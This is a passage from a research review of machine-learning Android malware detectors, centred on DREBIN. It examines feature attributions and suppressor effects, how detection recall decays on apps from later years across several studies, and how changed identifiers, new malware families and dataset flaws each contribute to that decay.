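Explanations also vary within families, so DREBIN does not always recognise a family by the same few features. The top-five lists for the 142 DroidKungFu apps contained 48 different features in total, and those for the 98 fakeinst apps also contained 48. The lists for the 30 batterydoctor apps contained only nine. Averages over a family, like those in the original DREBIN paper, can hide this variation.

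Members of a family nevertheless have much in common. Daoudi and colleagues calculated the Euclidean distance between apps, which for vectors of 1s and 0s is the square root of the number of strings on which two apps differ. On average, apps from the same family were closer together than apps from different families, and the differences were statistically significant for all ten families. This confirms that the feature set captures family resemblance. But the distance counts every string equally, so it does not show which of the shared strings the SVM relies on.

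A large weight doesn't guarantee that a feature is related to malware. The model may give a large weight to what statisticians call a suppressor, a feature that doesn't predict the label by itself but helps the model interpret another feature. In a medical example from *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a model may still need the patient's age to judge whether a reading is unusual.

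The smallest mathematical example, from *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), has two measurements:

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d

Here s is the signal of interest and d is a disturbance. The model recovers s by calculating x₁ − x₂, so the weights are +1 and −1, equal in size even though x₂ contains no information about s. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) proves that even the best possible classifier for such data gives a suppressor such as x₂ a nonzero weight, so this weight is not a fault in the training.

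A component name could play the same role. Suppose apps request the location permission either because they spy on the user or because they contain a certain advertising kit. Only spying apps are malicious, they are a minority, and the kit is equally common in both classes. An SVM can then minimise its errors with a bias of −1, a weight of +2 for the permission and a weight of −2 for the kit's activity name:

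| App | Permission | Kit's activity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither spies nor has the kit | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Spies, without the kit | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Has the kit, whether it spies or not | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The name has as large a weight as the permission, although by itself it doesn't indicate whether an app is malicious. The detector still depends on it, so if the developer of a benign app renames the kit's activity, the app's score rises from −1 to +1 and the detector raises a false alarm. The weights can therefore be used to predict reliably how renaming will change a verdict, but they are poor evidence of what distinguishes malware from benign software.

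### Newer attribution studies

Recent studies mostly use SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, which divides the difference between an app's score and the average score among the app's features. For a linear model whose features are treated as independent, the share of feature j is

φ_j = w_j (x_j − p_j)

where p_j is the fraction of apps in a reference sample that have the feature. Unlike DREBIN's own explanations, which list only strings that an app contains, SHAP can also credit a missing feature. If `getSystemService` had a weight of −1 and occurred in 90% of apps, its absence would add 0.9 to an app's score relative to the average.

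Researchers usually rank features by their mean absolute SHAP value. For a linear model, this is 2 p_j (1 − p_j) |w_j|, where p_j is the share of apps that have feature j and w_j is its weight, so rare features score low. A permission with a weight of 0.2 that half of all apps request scores 0.1. A component name with a weight of 1 that occurs in one app in a thousand scores only 0.002, even though it may decide the verdict for every app that has it. A feature can therefore rank low even if the detector depends on it in the way Daoudi and colleagues found in their renaming test. Suppressors can also distort the ranking, since any feature with a nonzero weight receives some of the attribution.

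*McNdroid* reports SHAP values for DREBIN-style features, summed by feature type. The training apps date from 2013, and the table gives each type's share of the total for test apps from 2014 and from 2018 to 2025.

| Feature type | 2014 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| URL domains | 24.4% | 22.9% |
| Requested permissions | 19.1% | 21.9% |
| Restricted API calls | 14.9% | 17.0% |
| Intent filters | 12.3% | 9.8% |
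| Suspicious API calls | 10.2% | 16.3% |

Web domains had the largest share in both periods. Component names were not among the top five types, and everything outside the top five made up only 19% of the total in 2014 and 12% later. Activity names do appear in Daoudi and colleagues' 2019 list, but *McNdroid* had already removed more than 99% of its features for being too rare or too common, probably including many component names. The domains of advertising networks and other shared services occur in enough apps to avoid being removed as too rare. The shares measure how much a feature type changes the scores, whether or not it changes them in the right direction, so a steady 23% doesn't mean that domains remained good evidence.

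A detector can rely on a common domain that shows where an app came from rather than what it does. In an experiment in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), researchers trained a linear SVM on DREBIN's features, using 10,000 benign apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app stores. The address `play.google.com` was among the five strongest indicators of a benign app. The SVM had partly learned to distinguish between the stores. When the researchers used malware from Google Play instead, recall fell from 0.964 to 0.846.

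Component names rank highly in *DroidTTP* (2025), which predicts an app's attack techniques from static features. For one technique, the features with high SHAP values included `org.telegram.ui.externalactionactivity` and `com.wh.updated.receiverstart`. The Telegram name probably comes from the messaging app's own code, which malware authors can copy and repackage. A third name ended in `gafbposjjimpluxmkwue`, which looks randomly generated and is unlikely to recur in unrelated malware. Predicting attack techniques is a different task from separating malicious apps from benign ones, so these results are only indirect evidence about malware detectors.

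Neural networks, like linear models, can rely on irrelevant features. Earlier studies had found that neural-network detectors for Windows malware focus too much on file metadata, but had not measured by how much. *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (2025) proposes measuring this with integrated gradients, a method that tracks how a model's output changes as each input moves from a neutral value to its actual one. The researchers add up the relevance that the method assigns to parts of the file that experts consider irrelevant.

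The important features can also change quickly. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) calculated monthly SHAP values for DREBIN-style features from 2013 to 2025 and compared the 100 most important features in consecutive months. The Jaccard distance (1 minus the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either) stayed close to 0.9, so only about 18 of the 100 features carried over from one month to the next. In an older dataset covering 2012 to 2018, the important features changed less. Some of the turnover in *LAMDA* is probably noise, because each month's ranking of 4,561 features was based on only 100 test apps. Comparing two samples of apps from the same month would help separate this noise from real change.

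## How much recall is lost on apps from later years?

Daoudi and colleagues got high scores for DREBIN by training and testing it on apps from the same years. Researchers now usually test detectors on apps newer than the training apps, largely because of *TESSERACT*, which Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues first released in 2018. Published F1 scores had reached 0.99 by then, and Pendlebury and colleagues asked whether Android malware classification was "a solved problem". Kan and colleagues released an extended version of the paper in 2024.

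### TESSERACT and time-ordered testing

A few researchers had already used time-ordered splits. Pendlebury and colleagues added the rules about matching dates and a realistic share of malware, and measured how the results of well-known detectors change when a test breaks these rules.

TESSERACT tested two detectors on 129,728 AndroZoo apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. It used its own reimplementation of DREBIN and the published code of MaMaDroid, which describes an app by the order in which its functions call one another. DREBIN's F1 was 0.91 in cross-validation and 0.76 when it trained on newer apps and tested on older ones. It fell to 0.58 when DREBIN trained on apps from 2014 and tested on those from 2015 and 2016, as a real detector would have to. MaMaDroid's F1 fell from 0.83 in cross-validation to 0.32 in the same test.

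Most of this loss is in recall. The table gives precision and recall, averaged over the 24 test months with AUT, and the total number of errors. The third detector is a neural network that uses the same features as DREBIN. Each detector appears twice, once trained on data that is a realistic 10% malware and once on data with the larger share of malware that Pendlebury and colleagues chose to raise recall.

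| Detector | Malware in training data | Precision | Recall | False alarms | Missed malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 10% | 0.75 | 0.48 | 965 | 3,851 |
| DREBIN | 50% | 0.58 | 0.74 | 3,728 | 1,793 |
| MaMaDroid | 10% | 0.77 | 0.20 | 274 | 5,689 |
| MaMaDroid | 50% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 4,160 | 2,689 |
| Neural network | 10% | 0.78 | 0.53 | 968 | 3,291 |
| Neural network | 25% | 0.66 | 0.65 | 2,284 | 2,346 |

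With realistic training data, DREBIN missed about half the malware of the next two years. Training on equal numbers of benign and malicious apps (second row) moves the boundary towards the benign side, and DREBIN then caught about three quarters of the malware but raised nearly four times as many false alarms. Lost recall therefore depends on the detector's settings, and two studies that choose different settings can report different losses from the same change in the apps.

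The neural network did better than DREBIN over the two years, although DREBIN was ahead in the first few months. Both had the same features, so the difference lies in how they used them. Pendlebury and colleagues suggest that a linear SVM puts too much weight on a few features that work best on the training data and may later become obsolete. This explanation would fit the account of component names given so far, but they did not test it.

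Performance fell much less on benign apps. In *Enabling Fair ML Evaluations for Security* (2018), a short companion paper, the same researchers trained an SVM on DREBIN features from 25,000 apps from 2015 and tested it month by month on 25,000 apps from 2016. Its performance on benign apps stayed high all year.

*Breaking Out from the Tesseract* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) reports that other researchers have since adopted the *TESSERACT* rules, and that two datasets from the same period can give very different results under them. A single split between training and test years is therefore weak evidence about how fast detectors decay in general.

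### Six detectors and eighteen splits

Tegegn and Rubin published the broadest test so far in October 2026. They first surveyed published detectors, searching 71 leading conferences and journals and narrowing 1,446 papers to 158. The survey shows how common identifier features are outside DREBIN. A detector can use several kinds of feature, so the shares of detectors using each kind add up to more than 100%.

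| Kind of feature | Share of the 158 detectors |
|---|---|
| API calls | 52% |
| Permissions | 46% |
| Intents | 18% |
| Call graphs (which function calls which) | 18% |
| App components | 14% |
| Raw bytes of the code | 11% |
| Hardware components | 9% |
| URLs | 6% |

Only a minority of detectors use components or URLs, so DREBIN, which uses both, is not typical. It still matters because 22% of the papers compare their own tool with it, more than with any other tool.

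Few of the 158 detectors are available to test. The developers or third parties had published code for 27 of them. Two of these need to run the apps, which no longer works well because most of the servers that the malware contacts have shut down. Of the other 25, 15 did not run without substantial repair. Tegegn and Rubin chose six of the remaining ten, two for each broad type of feature:

| Detector | What it reads from an app |
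|---|---|
| DREBIN | The eight feature sets, cut to the 1,000 top-ranked features |
| RevealDroid | Counts of API calls, reflection and calls from native code |
| MaMaDroid | Sequences of API calls, grouped by package |
| MalScan | The position of sensitive API calls in the app's call graph |
| DetectBERT | Code instructions, converted to numbers by a language model |
| InterpretDL | The bytes of the compiled code, treated as a greyscale image |

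They then tried to remove every known source of inflated scores from the data. When several apps shared a package name, they kept only the latest, so that a detector could not score well by recognising an earlier version of a test app. They took both benign and malicious apps from Google Play, with equal numbers of each for every year, and used fresh antivirus verdicts for the labels. This left 115,558 apps from 2011 to 2023. But repackaged malware often keeps the package name of the app it copies, so the package-name filter may have removed some of it and left a more varied set of malware than phone users would encounter.

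These apps formed ten splits, each with two years of apps for training and the next two years for testing. Two years of training data worked slightly better than one year, three years or all earlier years. Eight more splits used 35,754 malicious apps from VirusShare, a malware repository, and benign apps from AndroZoo.

### Recall in the first and second year after training

The table shows results for the ten AndroZoo splits, averaged over the detectors. Benign accuracy is the share of benign apps that the detectors classified as benign.

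| Training years | Test years | Recall, first year | Recall, second year | Benign accuracy, first year | Benign accuracy, second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2012 | 2013, 2014 | 68.2% | 52.7% | 88.1% | 82.0% |
| 2012–2013 | 2014, 2015 | 73.7% | 52.7% | 86.0% | 83.2% |
| 2013–2014 | 2015, 2016 | 68.4% | 63.4% | 91.2% | 88.8% |
| 2014–2015 | 2016, 2017 | 74.9% | 31.1% | 93.0% | 90.4% |
| 2015–2016 | 2017, 2018 | 83.5% | 78.7% | 93.1% | 89.3% |
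| 2016–2017 | 2018, 2019 | 87.3% | 80.1% | 93.1% | 90.8% |
| 2017–2018 | 2019, 2020 | 88.4% | 77.3% | 94.1% | 90.8% |
| 2018–2019 | 2020, 2021 | 78.4% | 63.1% | 94.8% | 93.6% |
| 2019–2020 | 2021, 2022 | 94.4% | 86.8% | 92.7% | 93.2% |
| 2020–2021 | 2022, 2023 | 85.7% | 87.8% | 98.2% | 98.1% |
| Average | | 80.3% | 67.4% | 92.4% | 90.0% |

On average, recall dropped by 12.9 percentage points between the first and second test year, while accuracy on benign apps dropped by only 2.4. Tegegn and Rubin conclude that most detectors default to "benign" when an app does not resemble their training data. A linear detector with a negative bias would behave this way.

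The change in recall varied widely between splits, with a fall of 43.8 points in the worst split and a rise of 2.1 in the latest one. Without the worst split, the average drop is 9.5 points. The worst split also had the largest training set, with 34,620 apps, so it is not clear that more data would have helped.

Recall varies partly because malware is harder to detect in some years than in others. The splits overlap, so the test year can be held fixed while only the age of the training data changes. For 2017, detectors trained on 2014 and 2015 caught 31.1% of the malware, while those trained on 2015 and 2016 caught 83.5%. The 2017 malware was therefore not especially hard to recognise for a detector that had seen malware from 2016. Across the nine test years that appear in both recall columns, 2014 to 2022, recall averages 81.6% when the training data end one year before the test year and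 65.1% when they end two years before, a difference of 16.5 points. The comparison isn't perfect, since RevealDroid failed on too many apps to be included in the last two splits, but it suggests that the simple year-to-year drop slightly understates how much recall a detector loses as it ages.

On the VirusShare splits, recall fell only from 86.0% to 83.8%. The benign and malicious apps in these splits came from different sources, which probably let the detectors use differences that were unrelated to behaviour and did not change over time.

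None of these figures measures the total loss since training, because even the first test year is later than all the training apps. A detector with 80.3% recall in that year may already have lost some recall.

### Why a realistic mix of apps lowers F1

Unlike recall, precision depends on how common malware is in the test. If m is the share of malware in the test set, r the recall and f the share of benign apps that the detector wrongly flags, then

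precision = m × r / (m × r + (1 − m) × f)

The worst split shows how much this matters. Over both test years together, the detectors caught 52.8% of its malware and wrongly flagged 8.3% of the benign apps. Suppose the test has 900 benign apps, and either 900 malicious apps or a random 100 of them:

| | Even mix | Nine benign apps per malicious one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious apps caught | 475 of 900 | 53 of 100 |
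| False alarms | 75 of 900 | 75 of 900 |
| Recall | 52.8% | 52.8% |
| Precision | 86% | 41% |
| F1 | 66% | 46% |

With the realistic mix, the detector makes only 53 correct detections and the same 75 false alarms, so more than half its alarms would be wrong, even though it looked precise in the balanced test.

F1 falls less for a detector that seldom flags benign apps. In the latest split, where recall was 86.6% and the detectors wrongly flagged only 1.9% of benign apps, the same calculation lowers F1 from 92% to 85%. Among the six detectors, the realistic mix on the AndroZoo data lowered MaMaDroid's F1 the least, by an average of 11.5%, and RevealDroid's the most, by an average of 26.0%.

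A test with too much malware can hide decay altogether. Pendlebury and colleagues repeated their time-ordered test with 90% malware in both the training and the test data. DREBIN's F1 was then 0.94 instead of 0.58, and MaMaDroid's was 0.96 instead of 0.32. These scores mean little, since a program that flagged every app would have a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.95. Changing the share of malware in the training data also contributed to the higher scores. Unlike a change in the test data, it alters recall, because it moves the classifier's decision boundary.

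### A detector that sees only package names

Tegegn and Rubin included SIM, their package-name classifier, to check what can be concluded from such scores. Across all the splits, SIM's F1 was about 5% lower than DREBIN's, which was the best of the six detectors overall. SIM beat all six in the AndroZoo split with training data from 2018 and 2019.

Identifiers chosen by developers can remain useful for classifying later apps. SIM never trained on apps from the test years, and the researchers had removed other versions of the same app, so some of the package names it learned must have kept appearing in different apps for a year or two. The likely reason is shared code, since the duplicate filter does not remove an advertising kit or a malicious module that many apps contain. SIM's limit of 1,000 names also favours such shared packages, because the ranking gives almost no weight to a name found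 in a single app.

If a list of names can nearly match a detector built on permissions and API calls, then, as Tegegn and Rubin stress, the score alone is not enough to conclude that the second detector has learned what malware does. This does not mean that DREBIN also works by recognising names. Two detectors can reach the same F1 in different ways, and a package name and a suspicious API call may both be signs of the same copied module. Renaming the packages in the test apps would help determine whether DREBIN relies on names, because it would severely reduce SIM's performance but would not affect a detector that relies on behaviour.

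The version of DREBIN in this comparison had only 1,000 features, ranked in the same way as SIM's names, so names from one app or a small family had almost no chance of being included. Memorising such names therefore cannot explain the recall this version lost, though it may still have depended on a few widespread names. It is not known whether DREBIN with its full vocabulary would have lost recall faster or slower on these splits.

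### Detectors without names missed many of the same apps

In the worst split, detectors that do not use identifier features held up no better than those that do, which is evidence against identifiers being the main reason for decay. All six detectors had a recall below 60%, and in 2017, the second test year, their recall averaged 31.1%, with a standard deviation of about 3 points.

The detectors also tended to fail on the same apps. Tegegn and Rubin found that, of the apps in this split that DREBIN or RevealDroid misclassified, 72.9% were misclassified by both. If two detectors with average error rates made their mistakes independently within each class, the overlap would be about 26%. About 85% of the errors in the split were missed malware, so the shared failures must have been mostly malicious apps.

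RevealDroid uses API calls, reflection and native code, but not component names or web addresses. MaMaDroid and MalScan also use API calls. The two detectors that read raw code might rely on identifiers, because compiled code contains class names and a neural network could learn them. But RevealDroid's results alone show that most of the malware DREBIN missed in this split was also hard to detect without identifiers. Something other than DREBIN's choice of features must have made it hard to detect, and Tegegn and Rubin attribute the difficulty to the data.

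This evidence comes from one difficult split, which the researchers picked because performance was worst there. In the split that trained on 2018 and 2019, the choice of detector did make a difference, as second-year recall varied far more between detectors, with a standard deviation of 21 points.

### What happens over a decade

Two test years are too few to show whether recall levels off or keeps falling. Haque and colleagues built *LAMDA* to study longer periods. It contains just over a million AndroZoo apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015, described by DREBIN-style features. They trained four kinds of model on apps from 2013 and 2014, held back the last month of each year to test the models on apps of the same age, and then tested them on all later years. The table shows LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees and had the highest recall of the four in every period, and a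 linear SVM, which had the lowest.

| | Held-out months, 2013–2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM: recall | 95.2% | 44.4% | 30.1% |
| SVM: benign apps wrongly flagged | 4.1% | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| SVM: F1 | 95.0% | 52.9% | 41.9% |
| LightGBM: recall | 98.3% | 49.5% | 35.9% |
| LightGBM: benign apps wrongly flagged | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| LightGBM: F1 | 97.5% | 59.5% | 47.2% |

Both models lost about half of their recall within three years, and more after that. They increasingly labelled every app benign, as Tegegn and Rubin's detectors did, rather than becoming erratic, since neither flagged more benign apps in the long run.

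The decline was uneven. LightGBM's recall for 2016 and 2017 averages 49.5%, with a standard deviation of 30.8 points. If repeated runs gave similar results, that implies a recall of roughly 80% in one year and 20% in the other. The yearly F1 scores fell sharply from 2016 to 2017, so 2017 was the year with the lower recall. Tegegn and Rubin found nearly the same pattern with different detectors, different cleaning and training data from 2014 and 2015: 74.9% in 2016 and 31.1% in 2017. Both teams used apps from AndroZoo, so the drop may reflect what AndroZoo collected in 2017 as much as it reflects Android malware. F1 in *LAMDA* partly recovered from 2019 to 2022 and fell again in 2024.

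The results for 2024 and 2025 are unreliable because *LAMDA* contains only 794 malicious apps from 2024 and 23 from 2025. Each year still counts as much in the average as 2020, which has 46,355. Having so few malicious apps also lowers precision. There are 44,640 benign apps from 2025, and wrongly flagging 1.3% of them would produce about 580 false alarms. Even a detector that caught all 23 malicious apps would then have a precision below 4%. The F1 scores for 2018 to 2025 therefore partly reflect the class balance. Recall doesn't have this problem, but the 2025 figure is based on only 23 apps.

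Another weakness is that Haque and colleagues built the vocabulary from apps of every year and kept the features that varied enough across the whole collection, a selection nobody could have made in 2014. The advantage may be small, because the models could not learn a useful weight for a string absent from their training apps. But this selection makes *LAMDA* a poor test of what happens when the vocabulary itself goes out of date.

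The size of the loss depends heavily on the dataset. Haque and colleagues trained the same models on 2012 apps from an older dataset, API Graph. LightGBM's recall was about 73% on apps from 2013, 51% on those from 2014, and 57% on average from 2015 to 2018. Recall fell by about 20 points and then recovered slightly, whereas on *LAMDA* it fell by more than 60 points.

*MARD* (2026) tested DroidEvolver, a detector designed to update itself, and found an even steeper fall in recall, from 78.4% on apps from 2018 to 8.0% on apps from 2021. DroidEvolver's F1 for 2021 was 13.6%, which implies a precision of about 44%, so here too low recall was the main reason for the low F1. *MARD* proposes a competing detector, for which it reports a recall of 82% to 89% throughout, and researchers seldom tune a rival's tool as carefully as their own. DroidEvolver's drop is therefore better read as an example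 of how bad decay can get than as a typical rate.

*McNdroid* repeats the long test with a stricter vocabulary, taken only from the 2013 training apps. With static features, LightGBM's F1 was 91.6% on apps from 2014, 40.3% on those from 2016 and 2017, and 35.7% on those from 2018 to 2025. The SVM's scores were 90.0%, 43.9% and 33.3%. The drop resembles the one in *LAMDA*, but it is not independent confirmation, because several of the same researchers built both datasets from AndroZoo with the same labeling rule. F1 also depends on the mix of apps, which changes from year to year.

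*McNdroid* also reports ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious app gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing would give 50%, and the measure does not depend on the mix of malicious and benign apps or on a cut-off. For LightGBM with static features, it fell from 98.4% for 2014 to 84.0% for 2018–2025, a much smaller drop than in F1. Old models still tend to rank malware above benign apps, so a lower cut-off would recover some of the lost recall but cause more false alarms, much as adding malware to the training data did in *TESSERACT*.

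Detectors can lose much of their performance on later apps even if they haven't learned any component names. *McNdroid* also tested features that contain no such names. With one set, which describes the structure of an app's call graph and its use of sensitive API calls, LightGBM's F1 fell from 91.5% to 32.6% and then 29.8%, slightly more than with DREBIN-style features. With another, which records what apps do when they run, including the domains they contact, F1 fell from 85.2% to 34.7% and then 25.3%. Sabbah, Jarrar and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Drift in ML-Based Android Malware Detection*, saw a similar problem with 185 static features such as permissions and intents. A random forest, another method based on decision trees, classified 97.7% of apps correctly when they ignored dates, but its accuracy varied widely when they trained it on one year and tested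 it on others, especially if the training year was before 2014.

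## Is the loss caused by changing names, new malware or flawed datasets?

Suppose a detector catches 90% of malware from the same period as its training apps, but only 40% of malware from three years later. Malware authors may have changed the names and web addresses the detector learned, or moved on to new kinds of malware. Or the researchers may have collected the later apps differently, making the test harder even though malware hardly changed. These causes can occur together, but they differ in which apps the detector misses and in what would restore its recall.

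| Cause | Apps the detector misses | What should restore recall |
|---|---|---|
| Changed names | Known families under new names | Putting the old names back |
| New malware | Families absent from the training data | Training on some apps from those families |
| Flawed datasets | Depends on how researchers collected the apps | Collecting training and test apps the same way |

A breakdown by family helps to separate renaming from new malware. Overall recall is an average,

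recall = Σ s_k × r_k

where s_k is family k's share of the malware and r_k is the share of that family the detector catches. Say all the early malware belongs to known families, of which the detector catches 90%. Later, known families make up 40% of the malware and the detector catches 70% of them, along with 20% of the new families. Its recall is then 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40. Of the 50 points lost, 42 come from the new families, 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.2), and only 8 from changes within known ones.

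Renaming can explain at most those 8 points. Reliance on names might explain more, because a detector that relied less on names and more on permissions and API calls might also have caught more of the new families.

### Two families behind most of the drop

Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023), in *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, made this kind of breakdown for Transcendent, a dataset of apps from 2014 to 2018 that extends the one used in *TESSERACT*. They trained a linear SVM with DREBIN's features on the first six months. A few of the dataset's 177 malware families make up most of the malware, so they kept only the five largest, after checking that performance still fell in a similar way. All five are adware or "riskware", a looser label for apps that may pose a security risk.

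For each later month, the researchers also trained an "oracle" on the original training data plus half of that month's apps, then tested it and the original SVM on the other half. If the oracle does much better, the month contained something learnable that the original training data lacked. A second oracle was trained on the original data plus only the malicious apps from the added half. It performed about as well as the first, so changes in benign apps contributed little to the loss.

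The gap between the oracle and the original model widened most sharply in months 25, 31 and 52. In month 25, almost all the extra malware the oracle caught came from Airpush. In the other two months, it came from Airpush and Dnotua. Dnotua was absent from the first six months. When Chow and colleagues added Dnotua apps from months 31 to 36 to the original training data, detection improved considerably, although F1 still dropped at some points.

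They also trained a separate SVM on each family, together with benign apps, and tested it on later months. They trained on the first six months, except for Dnotua, where they used months 31 to 37.

| Training family | Recall on later apps of the same family | Recall on Dnotua |
|---|---|---|
| Revmob | 100% | 0% |
| Dnotua | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Dowgin | 84.0% | 1.1% |
| Airpush | 51.4% | 0.2% |
| Kuguo | 36.8% | 1.2% |

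Training on other families did not enable the SVM to detect Dnotua. Renaming cannot explain this failure, because the SVM had never learned Dnotua's names. Renaming is a more plausible explanation for Airpush, since the SVM had trained on that family and still missed half of its later apps.

Kuguo's low figure is harder to interpret. The SVM trained on Dowgin, a similar adware family, caught 93.7% of later Kuguo apps, so they were still recognisable. The early Kuguo apps may have been too few or too alike to learn from. *McNdroid* also found that some families change much more than others, with large shifts in the static features of some, such as fusob and mecor.

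### What the oracles had learned

To find out what the original SVM lacked, Chow and colleagues compared its feature weights with the oracle's on the apps that only the oracle detected. The table lists the top three features for each family.

| Family | Feature | Mean weight, original | Mean weight, oracle | Share of family with it | Share of benign apps with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dnotua | `googletagmanager.com` | 0.69 | 41.65 | 88.6% | 39.2% |
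| Dnotua | `startService` | 0.61 | 33.97 | 88.0% | 6.1% |
| Dnotua | Launcher intent | 13.31 | 3.61 | 100% | 99.4% |
| Airpush | `market.android.com` | 0.96 | 86.40 | 51.5% | 0.7% |
| Airpush | `googletagmanager.com` | 0.79 | 21.61 | 64.3% | 39.2% |
| Airpush | `play.google.com` | 12.84 | 14.16 | 72.7% | 0.9% |

The table contains no component names. Most entries are web addresses, which count as identifier features, but these addresses belong to Google. A malware author can stop using `googletagmanager.com` or hide the string, but can't rename it. `startService` is an ordinary Android call that starts a background component.

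For the missed Dnotua apps, every feature outside the top three had a weight of zero. The original SVM relied mainly on the launcher intent, which nearly every app has, so it could hardly distinguish Dnotua from other apps. The misses were not caused by the disappearance of a name the model had learned.

Airpush changed its web addresses. In the first month, the top features of an SVM trained on Airpush included `revmob.com` and the permission `GET_ACCOUNTS`. By month 31 they included `market.android.com` and Airpush's own `apportal.airpush.com`. Changed identifiers may therefore explain some of the recall lost on Airpush, though the study doesn't separate their effect from that of changes in the code.

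An identifier may also remain useful over time. For Revmob, the address `revmob.com` was the strongest feature in each month examined, and the SVM caught every later Revmob app. Chow and colleagues attribute this to the address, but they also report that only about 11% of Revmob apps contain it, which is hard to reconcile with their explanation.

### Two datasets, two rates of decay

If malware alone determined how fast detectors age, two datasets from the same years should give similar results. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compares two such datasets, Transcendent and API Graph, for 2014 to 2018. Both follow the *TESSERACT* rules on dates and the share of malware. The table shows the average F1 over the year after training, across four training years and, in the last two columns, for two of those years separately.

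| Detector | API Graph, average | Transcendent, average | Transcendent, 2016 to 2017 | Transcendent, 2017 to 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| DeepDREBIN | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| MalScan | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| RAMDA | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.74 |

DeepDREBIN is a neural network that uses DREBIN's features. RAMDA uses permissions, intents and sensitive API calls. Every detector scored 0.16 to 0.20 lower on Transcendent, a difference as large as some of the losses that researchers attribute to ageing.

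The mix of malware families explains part of the loss. In Transcendent, new families steadily replaced those in the 2014 training data, while API Graph showed no such trend. If the months in the oracle study start right after the first half of 2014, Dnotua became common in January 2017 (month 31). This would fit the table, where all four detectors scored much lower on 2017 after training on 2016 than they did on 2018, when their training data included 2017. Between the 2016 and 2017 tests, DREBIN's F1 fell from 0.75 to 0.63. RAMDA and MalScan use neither component names nor web addresses, yet RAMDA's F1 fell by the same amount, from 0.56 to 0.44, while MalScan's rose from 0.42 to 0.53.

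In a different collection of apps, Tegegn and Rubin's detectors caught 83.5% of the malware from 2017 after training on apps from 2015 and 2016. The choice of apps can therefore determine whether detection appears to collapse in a given year.

The number of antivirus detections required to label an app as malware also matters. API Graph requires 15 and Transcendent requires four. When Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues resampled API Graph's malware with a threshold of two, the average F1 of HCC, a neural network that also learns from family labels, fell from 0.84 to 0.77. Over the last 18 months it fell to 0.68. A high threshold excludes malware that few scanners recognise, and can make a detector appear to degrade more slowly than it would in use.

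Dates are another source of error. Transcendent orders apps by a build date stored in their code, which an attacker can alter and Android's development tools have removed by default since 2016. The researchers sampled apps from AndroZoo twice under Transcendent's rules, once from everything available in 2025 and once from only what it held in 2019. The 2025 samples had more malware from known families in 2017 and 2018, so the collection date can also change how much new malware a test contains.

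### Learning the store instead of the malware

Malware and benign apps often come from different stores, even when researchers take both from AndroZoo. According to *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, an app drawn at random from AndroZoo has about an 80% chance of coming from Google Play, while an app with at least ten antivirus detections has a 70% chance of coming from a Chinese store. Requiring many detections to label an app as malware can therefore separate the classes by store as well as by behaviour.

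This is how `play.google.com` became one of DREBIN's strongest signs of a benign app, but removing web addresses would not have solved the problem. The researchers ran the same test with OPSEQS, which describes an app by its sequences of code instructions. OPSEQS's recall fell from 0.883 to 0.734 when all the malware came from Google Play instead of Chinese stores, a slightly larger drop than DREBIN's. Neither set of results takes dates into account, so none of this loss is due to ageing.

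Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues extended the test to five detectors. They collected 15,000 benign and 15,000 malicious apps from Google Play, and the same number of each from other stores. In the table, "mixed" means benign apps come from one source and malware from the other, and "swapped" means the test reverses the two sources. The scores are F1.

| Training and test data | DREBIN | MalScan | RAMDA |
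|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play, tested on Google Play | 0.776 | 0.841 | 0.524 |
| Google Play, tested on other stores | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.227 |
| Mixed, tested on the same mix | 0.899 | 0.814 | 0.844 |
| Mixed, tested on the swapped mix | 0.082 | 0.080 | 0.061 |

In the mixed data, the detectors had mostly learned to tell the stores apart, so their scores collapsed when the sources were swapped. The second row is more relevant to decay, because both classes came from one store in training and from another in testing, and F1 still fell by more than half. If the mix of stores in a dataset shifts from year to year, a detector can appear to decay for that reason alone.

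A detector that learns to recognise which store an app came from can also hide its loss of accuracy over time if malware and benign apps come from different sources in both the training and test data, as they did in Tegegn and Rubin's VirusShare tests. Dataset flaws are common. Of 42 Android datasets that Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues reviewed, 40 broke at least three of the review's five recommendations, and more than half mixed app sources.

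### Copies of the same app

Repackaged copies of an app can end up in both the training and the test data, which inflates the detector's score because it has already seen that malware. If many copies appear in the same month, a single mistake is also counted many times.

In *R+R*, Alam, Bhusal and Rastogi (2024) measured both effects with DREBIN-style features of apps from 2019 to 2021. They counted apps with identical feature vectors as copies, and about half of the training apps were copies. They used the validation data to tune their models, then trained the models on apps up to June 2020 and tested them on apps from the next 18 months.

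| Model | F1 with copies | F1 without copies | Recall with copies | Recall without copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 63.6% | 46.6% | 53.0% | 34.4% |
| Neural network | 66.2% | 53.6% | 54.2% | 40.5% |
| XGBoost | 63.7% | 59.5% | 51.1% | 47.9% |

The linear SVM, DREBIN's own method, lost more than a third of its recall when the researchers removed the copies. XGBoost, which combines decision trees, lost much less. Copies therefore affect both how good the methods look and which one looks best.

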